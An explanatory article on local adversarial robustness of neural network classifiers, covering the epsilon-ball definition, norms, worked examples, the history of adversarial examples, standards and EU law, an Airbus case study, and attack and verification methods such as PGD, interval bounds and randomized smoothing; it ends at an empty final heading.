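# Local adversarial robustness as a specification: what the epsilon-ball property guarantees and what it leaves out

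## What does the epsilon-ball property say?

Local adversarial robustness is a property of classifiers, programs that give each input one label from a fixed list. A classifier has the property at a photograph if it gives the same label to that photograph and to every slightly altered version of it. A number, ε (epsilon), sets how much alteration counts as slight, and researchers call the set of all these altered versions the epsilon-ball. Researchers are mostly interested in neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A network can label ordinary photographs well and still change its answer when someone alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call an input made to cause an error an adversarial example.

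The property also serves as a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do. Engineers can test a system against a specification or prove that the system meets it. Specifications for neural networks are hard to write because nobody can define, for example, a picture of a cat in terms of pixel values. That difficulty is a large part of the reason for training a network in the first place. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, say that engineers can either write properties by hand for each system or look for properties that every network ought to have, such as robustness. Robustness requires only that two nearly identical pictures get the same answer, so engineers can specify it without describing a cat.

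### Images, scores and labels

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual convention, in which a grey image has one number between 0 and 1 per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, where similar images lie close together.

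For each input, the network computes one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. An MNIST classifier, for example, computes ten scores, one for each digit. The classifier outputs only the label, not the margin between the highest score and the next. The points where two labels tie for the highest score form the decision boundary, and the classifier's answer changes only where an input crosses it.

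### How large is a change?

To define a small change, one needs a measure of size. Mathematicians call such a measure a norm, and Carlini and Wagner list three that the literature on adversarial examples uses widely:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. A limit on it gives every colour value the same allowance and lets all of them use it at once.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
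- The L0 measure counts how many pixels have changed, however much each one changed.

These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Turning one pixel of an MNIST image from black to white is a change of size 1 under L0, L2 and L-infinity. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 is a change of size 784 under L0, 0.28 under L2 and 0.01 under L-infinity.

The norm also determines the shape of the ball. When an input has two numbers, the L2 ball is a disc and the L-infinity ball is a square. Most work on proving robustness uses the L-infinity ball, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

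### The property in symbols

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x. The classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x).

The double bars stand for the size of the change under the chosen norm. The property requires every input within distance ε of x to get the same label as x. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing such specifications, adds the condition that x′ must still be a valid image, with all its values between 0 and 1.

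The property must hold for every input in the ball, so a single exception violates it, however rare exceptions are. There are too many inputs to check one by one. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may move up or down by as many as eight of the 256 levels in which computers usually store colour, each value has up to 17 possibilities, and the number of images in the ball has about 3,780 digits. Programs that prove the property, called verifiers, therefore analyse the whole ball at once.

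Requiring the label to stay the same under every change is also much stricter than requiring it to stay the same under random noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, found that image classifiers tolerate typical random noise larger than the smallest harmful change, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. For 3,072 inputs, the square root is about 55. A failure of the property therefore shows that a harmful change exists, but not whether random noise would ever produce it.

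### A worked example

Take a classifier with two inputs, a and b, and the score

3a − 2b − 0.5.

The classifier gives one label when the score is positive and another when it is negative, so the boundary is the line where the score is zero. At the point (0.6, 0.4), the score is 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5. How far can the point move before the label changes?

Under the L-infinity norm, both inputs may change by up to ε. The score falls most when a decreases by ε and b increases by ε, which reduces the score by 3ε + 2ε = 5ε. The score reaches zero when 5ε = 0.5, so the boundary is 0.1 away, at the point (0.5, 0.5).

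Under the L2 norm, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it. Each unit of distance along this path changes the score by √(3² + 2²) = √13, or about 3.61, so the boundary is 0.5/√13, or about 0.139, away. Franceschi and his co-authors prove that, for any linear score, the distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights under L-infinity, or by the Euclidean length of the weight vector under L2.

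When ε is 0.12, the classifier is robust at this point in L2, because 0.12 is less than 0.139, but not in L-infinity, because 0.12 is more than 0.1. The point (0.48, 0.52) is a counterexample in L-infinity, with a score of −0.1. Each input has moved by exactly 0.12, but the straight-line distance is about 0.17, so the point is inside the L-infinity square and outside the L2 disc. A statement that a classifier is "robust at 0.12" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the norm.

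The same arithmetic gives one explanation of why tiny changes to an image can have large effects. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) point out that an L-infinity change of ε can move a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that this sum is usually large when there are many inputs. Suppose a score depends on 3,072 colour values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 0.03 moves the score by 0.0003, but changing all of them by 0.03, each in its most damaging direction, moves it by more than 0.9. Neural networks are not linear, and their boundaries have no formula this simple, but the distance from an input to the nearest boundary means the same thing for them. *When to Trust AI* (2023) calls this distance the maximal safe radius.

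### The usual radius: 8/255

The usual L-infinity radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Computers usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this radius lets each value move up or down by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses this radius and also an L2 radius of 0.5. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it halves the L-infinity radius to 4/255. Undefended networks can fail under much smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner made one ImageNet classifier err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

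Neither the L-infinity ball nor the L2 ball contains the other, so a proof for one leaves part of the other uncovered. If all 3,072 values move by the full 8/255 that the L-infinity limit allows, the L2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times RobustBench's L2 radius of 0.5. A change of L2 length 0.5 can also fall entirely on one colour value and move it by half its range, which the L-infinity limit forbids.

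### Unchanged, or unchanged and correct?

The definition above compares the classifier's labels only with each other, not with the true label, which is the one that a careful human or the task itself would give. A classifier that gives every input the same label therefore satisfies the definition everywhere, at any radius, but is useless. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses this constant classifier as its example of a robust classifier with a high error rate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about certificates, which are proofs that the label cannot change within a stated distance. If the network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

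*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts definitions of adversarial robustness by what they compare with the classifier's answer at the altered input x′. Some use the classifier's own answer at x, as the formula above does. Others use the true label of x. Diochnos and his co-authors prefer to use the true label of x′, since only then does a failure always mean that the classifier has made a mistake. The three definitions agree if the classifier was right at x and the true label stays constant nearby. Without those assumptions they can differ, and Diochnos and his co-authors found that they gave significantly different results on a simple learning problem with strings of bits.

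In the two-input example, suppose the line 3a − 2b = 0.5 is also the true border between the two classes, so the classifier never errs. It still lacks local robustness at (0.6, 0.4) for an L-infinity radius of 0.12, because it correctly gives (0.48, 0.52) a different label. A perfect classifier must fail the epsilon-ball property close to a true border. Comparison with the true label of x is nevertheless the most widely used version, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). It is also easier to apply, because it needs only one known label per test image, whereas comparison with the true label of x′ needs the right answer at every point in the ball.

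### One property, three uses

Engineers and researchers use the property in three ways, and a good result in one does not count as a good result in the others.

A verifier can prove the epsilon-ball property at a single input. The Vehicle tutorial does this for two MNIST images at a radius of 0.005, with a separate verdict for each because a network is unlikely to be robust around every image in a data set. Each proof covers every point in its own ball but doesn't establish anything about images outside it.

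Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose predicted label stays the same throughout the ball. At a radius of zero, this is ordinary accuracy. An input counts against robust accuracy if the classifier mislabels it or if it lies too close to the decision boundary, as *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) explains. Robust accuracy is usually too hard to compute exactly, so attacks give an upper bound and proofs give a lower bound.

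*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the RobustBench results for 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024, all at an epsilon of 8/255. Their average accuracy under attack, called robust accuracy, was 53.44%. The most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Out of every 1,000 test images, it therefore got about 64 wrong without any attack, and the attacks overturned a correct answer on roughly 183 more. Robust accuracy is measured over the whole test set, so an operator cannot tell from it whether the model would classify the next image correctly under attack.

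The property can also be a goal for training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, δ for a change inside the ball, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct label. The inner step searches for the most damaging change to each training image, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. Because the loss depends on y, this trains the network to be both correct and stable. In practice the inner step finds a damaging change but not provably the worst one, so training this way does not guarantee robustness. The network also tends to lose some ordinary accuracy. Bunzel puts the average drop on CIFAR-10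 at 7.59 percentage points, compared with ordinary training of the same or a closely related network design.

### A stand-in for something else

People want a label to stay fixed inside a mathematical ball mainly because they want outcomes such as a car stopping at a stop sign. The fixed label is a proxy, a property that people measure in place of another that matters more to them but that they cannot measure or even state exactly. A proxy is useful to the extent that it correlates with that other property.

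Local robustness involves several substitutions of this kind. First, it uses the norm as a proxy for human perception, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) observes of most methods for making adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches perception perfectly, and Mądry and his co-authors call for fuller notions of similarity. Second, it uses the checked inputs as a proxy for all the others. *Verification of Neural Networks Local Differential Classification Privacy* (2023) notes that ideally one would prove robustness at every valid input, but in practice researchers study it locally. Third, it uses a stable label as a proxy for a system that does no harm. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) justifies verification in safety-critical tasks by the need for some assurance that the model will not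 fail, since failure can endanger lives. However, a verifier proves only that one label does not change within one ball.

Croce and his co-authors call robustness to small changes of this kind "necessary but not sufficient". "Necessary" needs a qualification, because even a perfect classifier fails the test near a true border between classes. The insufficiency matters more. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network keeps the label "stop sign" throughout the ball around one photograph. That proof is a reason to expect the car to stop only if three other conditions hold. The label must be correct for every image in the ball. The images that the car's camera takes on the road must fall inside that ball or another that someone has checked, whether the changes come from an attacker, rain or a dirty lens. The rest of the car must turn a correct label into a safe action. The definition guarantees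 none of these conditions, so local robustness alone does not show that the car will behave safely.

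## Why did it become the standard specification?

### The discovery of adversarial examples

People were fooling classifiers long before 2013. Spammers disguised suspicious words and added innocent ones to get past filters, and researchers had worked out how to evade simple classifiers systematically. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) described a method that also works on more complex classifiers, including neural networks. The attacker starts with a malicious file and changes it step by step, each time in the direction that most lowers the classifier's "malicious" score, while keeping it within a maximum distance of the original.

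That limit has the same form as the epsilon-ball, but here the distance measured the attacker's effort, and the changes did not have to be invisible. In the main test, the classifier detected malware in PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF, but removing them may break the file, so the distance was the number of keywords added. With five to ten additions, malicious files almost always got past a linear classifier. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker could not see inside the real classifier and developed the attack on a substitute trained on only 100 files.

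Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know what image networks had learned. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that would make the network give that label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they searched for a change that was small and gave the network a low loss on the wrong label. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image they tried, on every network, including one with about a billion parameters. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich". Szegedy and his co-authors named such inputs adversarial examples, and later work, such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), usually credits them with the discovery.

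Researchers expected networks to make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, but not on inputs almost identical to familiar ones. The networks classified new photographs well, even ones that differed greatly in detail from every training image, so a nearly exact copy of a training image should have been the easiest case. Szegedy and colleagues describe this expectation as a smoothness assumption, under which the network should still favour the correct label within some small radius of a training image.

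Random noise did much less damage, which made the result more surprising. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some adversarial images also fooled a second network trained on different data. Szegedy and his co-authors trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and altered images to fool the first. The second misclassified 5.9% of these images, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the changes by more than half, it misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

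"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every ordinary image, just as every point on the number line has a fraction close to it. If so, an ordinary test set would almost never contain one, and measuring test accuracy would not reveal the problem. Researchers needed a requirement that covered the inputs between the test images.

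### Borrowing a label

Testing a classifier on new inputs requires knowing the right answers, and no one has a pixel-level definition of objects from which to derive them. The epsilon-ball property avoids this problem by reusing labels. Engineers take a photograph that a person has already labelled "stop sign" and require the classifier to give the same label to every image within epsilon of it. One human judgement then covers more images than anyone could look at. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the same shortcut in adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images. The method "copies labels from nearby points" instead of having a person label each altered image.

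Copying a label needs a justification, and the early papers give different ones. For Szegedy and his co-authors, the label carries over because the change is imperceptible. In the PDF experiment, it carries over because the attacker only adds material, which leaves the malicious code in place. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that when the classes are well separated, a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences smaller than the sensor's precision. An image that stores 256 levels of brightness, for example, loses any difference smaller than about 1/255 of the range.

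The precision argument is the most convincing of these, but it supports only a very small radius, 1/255. The usual radius on CIFAR-10 is eight times as large. On MNIST, Goodfellow and his co-authors used a radius of 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels. They justified it separately, arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper and that people can still read the altered digits. So the property is close to self-evident at radii much smaller than researchers normally use, but at larger radii it depends on a judgement about what people see in a particular kind of image.

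### Why researchers chose this property

Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that networks for aircraft and cars were safe to use. The usual ways of making software reliable, such as code review, don't work on a network because nobody wrote its rules and nobody can read them. Katz and colleagues chose robustness as a property "desirable for every network". They reasoned that a network learns from a limited number of examples, and engineers want it to behave well on inputs that nobody used for training or testing. Engineers can ask for smooth behaviour without knowing what those inputs will be. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that local robustness covers only the points someone checks, and that someone must choose a radius for each.

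The property requires only a classifier and a way to measure distance, so it can be defined for nearly any kind of input. But a distance that suits one kind of input may not suit another, and Biggio and colleagues say the choice depends on the application. For example, an ordinary ball around a PDF's keyword counts would include files with keywords removed, which the attacker may be unable to produce. It would also treat every keyword as equally easy to add.

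The property also requires little expert knowledge of the task. The labels come with the data set, so an expert is needed only to choose the radius, which depends on how large a change can be without altering the correct answer. A change in brightness that leaves a handwritten 7 readable might hide a hairline fracture in an X-ray. Researchers who use the customary radius can skip consulting an expert, but they haven't established that the radius suits their task.

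The epsilon-ball property is mathematically convenient. In an L-infinity ball, each pixel has a lower and an upper limit, so an MNIST image needs 784 pairs of limits. The property fails if any input within those limits gives one of the nine other digits the highest score. Many networks consist of weighted sums and an operation called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a verifier can treat the problem as linear constraints plus the ReLUs. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and his co-authors built, either finds an input that breaks the property or proves that there is none. The L2 norm fits this scheme less well because it involves squares.

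Local robustness was also easier to check than global robustness. A global check compares every pair of nearby inputs in a region, so Reluplex had to analyse two copies of the network at once. In 2017 it could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

Researchers could make progress on local robustness because it is easy to write down as upper and lower limits on pixels. That doesn't make it more important for safety than properties that are harder to write down. For example, it matters more that a car stops for pedestrians, but nobody can express that requirement as limits on pixels.

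The remaining argument is that robustness is a minimum requirement for any sensible classifier. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends the property partly on these grounds and calls it necessary for "conceptual soundness". If a network changes its answer about a picture of a stop sign when a person can see no difference, it is probably relying on something other than what makes the picture a stop sign. Goodfellow and his co-authors compare such classifiers to a Potemkin village, whose false fronts look convincing only from the expected direction.

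This is the best argument for the property, but it applies only to failures. A failure at a small radius, well away from any border between classes, is evidence that something is wrong with the network. Passing is much weaker evidence that anything is right with it, since a constant classifier also passes.

### One number for comparing networks

Researchers also wanted a score for comparing networks. Once they agree on a data set, a norm and a radius, they can rank networks by robust accuracy, as RobustBench does. An annual competition ranks verifiers in a similar way. The shared setting made it easy to publish an improvement, and the literature grew quickly. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* cites an estimate that there would probably be more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness by 2024, and says the attacks in them typically stay inside a norm ball.

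Small differences in certified robustness scores may mean little. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports on ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. A verifier tried to prove each network locally robust at 100 test images, with a radius of 0.007. It succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points. The paper also surveys eleven others that propose ways to improve certified robustness. The largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points, and none gave a confidence interval.

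The comparison is somewhat unfair to those eleven papers. The ten networks had ordinary training, and networks trained for robustness may vary less. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, so part of the variation may come from how hard each network was to analyse. And the experiment concerned proofs, whereas RobustBench's main scores come from attacks. The experiment still gives good reason to distrust a ranking that separates two networks by two or three points when each was trained only once.

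The property also appears in guidance on safety assurance, the work of collecting evidence that a system is safe enough to use. In *Verification of the learned model*, on the University of York's website, Grese and Pasareanu recommend formal verification of local robustness for safety-critical networks. They also describe a narrower version that rules out one mistake. For a network that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast, an engineer could prove that no input close to a given "fast" example gets the label "slow". This version requires more knowledge of the task, because someone has to decide which mistake is dangerous.

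### What standards and the law ask for

Standards bodies and regulators use "robustness" and "stability" more broadly than researchers do. As of late 2026, none of the three main texts discussed here legally requires proof of an epsilon-ball property.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, part of the international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers the use of mathematical proof to assess networks. It defines stability as the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. Anyone who wants to prove that a network copes with noisy inputs must state a stability property and the set of inputs over which it should hold. An epsilon-ball could be that set, but the stability requirements don't specify a norm or radius. One of the standard's examples requires a photograph of a car to keep its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees.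 Even a small rotation can turn a dark pixel at the edge of the car into a bright one, so most of the rotated images lie far outside a ball of radius 8/255.

The standard also advises against stability properties for chaotic systems, in which a tiny difference in the input can correctly produce a large difference in the output. ISO/IEC's draft of the next part refers to "specified perturbations", which leaves the choice of perturbation to the user. The standards are voluntary and bind an organisation only if a contract or regulator requires them or the organisation chooses to adopt them.

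EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, comes closer to the research definition. According to *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024), its guidance lists local stability among the properties to assess when verifying a trained model. That guidance consists of non-binding concept papers. The second issue dates from March 2024 and the proposed third issue from 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). In November 2025 the agency also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which its September 2026 account still describes as a proposal. The same account suggests that authorities ask applicants how they verified a model's robustness, without prescribing a norm or a radius.

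EASA wrote those specifications in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that contains Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their makers must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The article does not specify a norm, radius or method of proof. A company could offer a certificate as part of its evidence, but the article also covers faults and the system's surroundings, which go well beyond small changes to an input.

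The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. Under the original text, they start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates. The Act applies to aviation through an amendment to the existing aviation regulation, so EASA is writing its own specifications.

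### Airbus: adapting the property to stress predictions

Ducoffe and her co-authors, all at Airbus, adapted the property to a real engineering task. Their networks are surrogates, fast substitutes for slow engineering simulations. Each one takes 216 numbers describing the loads on an aircraft and predicts 81 stresses in its structure. With accurate predictions, an airline could maintain each aircraft according to its own history instead of assuming the worst for the whole fleet.

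A surrogate predicts quantities, so there is no label to hold fixed. The engineers required small changes in load to cause only small changes in predicted stress, as they expect from the physics. Each load may rise or fall by up to 5% of its own value. Write fᵢ(x) for the stress numbered i that the network predicts from loads x, and x′ for the altered loads. For every stress, the network must then satisfy

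|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10, and

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05 × |fᵢ(x)| otherwise.

The fixed allowance for small stresses keeps the limit from shrinking to almost nothing when the prediction is near zero. These numbers reflect safety requirements from experts in aircraft structures, even though the standard argument for local robustness is supposed to make such experts unnecessary.

Airbus had previously checked stability by trying random changes, which was slow and incomplete. Ducoffe and colleagues instead ran an attack to find failures quickly, then a fast proof method that can be inconclusive, and finally a slower one that always reaches an answer given enough time. They applied this sequence to 1,000 test points representative of normal operation. A network trained for 2 passes through the data failed at 442 points and one trained for 500 passes failed at 448, so longer training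 did not improve stability. The verifiers proved the property at all the other points.

These were research prototypes, less mature than the models Airbus was preparing for use. The failures do not necessarily mean that the predictions were wrong. Suppose a stress is the difference between two effects, 100 − 80 = 20. If the first effect rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the true stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29. The property allows a change of only 1, so even a perfect surrogate would fail, just as a perfect classifier fails close to a true border. Ducoffe and her co-authors had called their requirement "very permissive", but after seeing the results they proposed training the networks for stability and investigating whether the limits should be looser.

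## How is the property tested and proved, and how far have the methods got?

The Airbus engineers attacked their networks first, then tried a fast proof, and used a slow, exhaustive method only on the cases still undecided. Most checks of local robustness combine these steps in some way. A successful attack shows that the property fails, but if the attack is unsuccessful, a proof is still needed to show that the property holds. Attempting one may take hours or never finish.

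A very small network can illustrate most of the methods. It has two inputs, a and b, and the output

ReLU(a + b − 0.5) − ReLU(a − b).

A positive output means the label holds. At (0.5, 0.5), the output is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. How far can each input move before the output stops being positive?

### Searching for a counterexample

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the ball and computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each input value would affect the network's scores. It then moves every value by a fixed amount in the direction that favors a wrong label. If the new point lies outside the ball, PGD replaces it with the nearest point inside. It repeats this process until the label changes or it reaches its iteration limit.

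Suppose the radius is 0.15 under the L-infinity norm, so that a and b can each range from 0.35 to 0.65. PGD starts at (0.45, 0.55), where the output is 0.5, and takes steps of 0.1. Lowering both inputs lowers the output, so the first step leads to (0.35, 0.45), where the output is 0.3. The second step would lead to (0.25, 0.35), which is outside the ball, so PGD moves to the nearest point inside it, (0.35, 0.35), where the output is 0.2. Further steps find nothing lower, so PGD ends without a counterexample. None exists in this case, but PGD cannot prove that. On a real network, it can get stuck at a point that no small step improves while a counterexample lies elsewhere in the ball.

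*Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a testing tool, uses typical settings for CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 100 steps per image. Four steps can move a colour value from the centre of the ball to its edge, and the other 96 refine the combination of values.

AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench ranking, runs four attacks and counts an image as a failure if any of them changes a correct label. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and the fourth ignores gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image. The fourth is included because some defences make the gradient useless without removing the counterexamples, so PGD fails and the network looks robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as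 widely considered the most reliable test of robustness, but its results are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence works against the known attacks and then does worse against stronger ones, or against the same ones with better settings.

The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition gives some idea of how much PGD misses. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then attempts a quick proof. On 200 problems with CIFAR-100 images, SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples, as many as any other tool. On 60 artificial problems, some with counterexamples that the designers had hidden from PGD, it found none, while the best tool found 45. PGD therefore seems to miss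 little on ordinary image networks, but it can miss every counterexample on a network built to defeat it.

### A proof by hand

Interval bounds are the simplest way to prove the property. Instead of following one point through the network, the verifier follows a range of values for each quantity. With a radius of 0.1, a and b each lie between 0.4 and 0.6:

- a + b − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and its ReLU has the same range.
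- a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2.
- The output is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

The output is positive everywhere in the ball, which proves the property for infinitely many points with a few additions and subtractions.

At a radius of 0.15, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the proof fails even though the true minimum is 0.2. Interval bounds combine the smallest value of the first ReLU, which occurs only at (0.35, 0.35), with the largest value of the second, which occurs only at (0.65, 0.35). A negative bound therefore means only that this method can't determine whether the property holds.

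A verifier can recover the proof by splitting the ball into two parts according to the sign of a − b. Where a is at most b, the second ReLU is zero and the output is a + b − 0.5, which is at least 0.2. Where a is at least b, the output is (a + b − 0.5) − (a − b) = 2b − 0.5, which is also at least 0.2. The output is positive in both parts, so the property holds. The split works because the output is linear in each part, so the verifier can find its exact minimum there.

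Many current verifiers also use linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals. They enclose each uncertain ReLU between straight lines, so the calculation keeps track of how the ReLU depends on the inputs. At a radius of 0.15, ReLU(a − b) is never more than 0.5(a − b) + 0.15. Substituting that line gives an output of at least 0.5a + 1.5b − 0.65, which is never less than 0.05. This proves the property without a split. In this example, interval bounds succeed at any radius below 0.125, linear bounds below about 0.167, and splitting below 0.25, where the property fails.

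Branch-and-bound automates the procedure. The verifier computes a bound for the whole ball and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it splits on one ReLU, computes a bound for each part, and continues with the parts that are still undecided. A verifier is complete if it always reaches the right answer given enough time. One that uses bounds alone is incomplete, because it may return "unknown" for a ball that is robust.

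### Why exact checking is hard

Only unstable ReLUs, whose input can be either positive or negative within the ball, need a split. In the example, a − b is unstable, but a + b − 0.5 stays positive at every radius below 0.25. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Deeper networks usually have more unstable ReLUs, and so do networks checked over larger balls. Good bounds let a verifier discard most cases early, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

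Katz and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this when they proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. No one has found a method that is fast in every case for any NP-complete problem, and such a method for one would give a fast method for all the others. The proof shows that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A clause might be "x is true, or y is true, or z is false".

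One version of the encoding uses a network input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It needs two kinds of building block:

- For the clause above, ReLU(z − x − y) equals 1 when the clause is broken (x = 0, y = 0, z = 1) and 0 for every other combination of true and false.
- For each variable x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) equals 0 when x is exactly 0 or 1 and is positive anywhere in between.

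The network adds up the outputs of each kind of block. Both totals are zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and no clause is broken, so any set of inputs that makes both totals zero solves the puzzle. The permitted inputs form an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. A verifier that could always search such a ball quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

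NP-completeness concerns the worst case and does not make every network hard to check. The 2026 competition included 100 problems that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### Training networks to be robust, or provably robust

Adversarial training, the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues, uses PGD for its inner step. PGD can miss the most damaging change, so it can underestimate the worst-case loss.

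Certified training replaces the attack with a bound, usually an interval bound, which can overestimate the worst-case loss but never underestimates it. In the small example, a PGD run that stops after one step reports a minimum output of 0.3, interval bounds report −0.1, and the truth is 0.2. A popular method called MTL-IBP trains on a mixture of the two losses:

α × (loss from the bound) + (1 − α) × (loss from the attack).

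A larger α generally makes the network easier to prove robust but less accurate on unaltered images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that most papers tune this balance to a single setting and report only that. When they searched for each method's best trade-offs, many older methods improved on their published results, and recent progress looked much smaller, particularly at larger radii.

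### Randomized smoothing

Branch-and-bound is too slow for many large networks. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's predicted labels. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and returns the label the classifier predicts most often. This procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and any guarantee applies to it, not to the original network.

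Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is more than one half, no change with an L2 size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. When q, the probability of the runner-up label, is also available, the formula becomes R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

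The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. If such a classifier gives the winning label with probability p, its boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the image, and moving the image that far ties the vote. No other classifier with the same p can lose its majority over a shorter distance.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the program estimates it from the votes, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius rises to 1.91. An L2 ball needs a radius of at least 1.74 to contain the usual L-infinity ball on CIFAR-10, so 1,000 votes are too few at this noise level, even if they all agree. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample produced too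 large a radius, not the chance that a perturbation inside the ball will change the label.

### Lipschitz certificates

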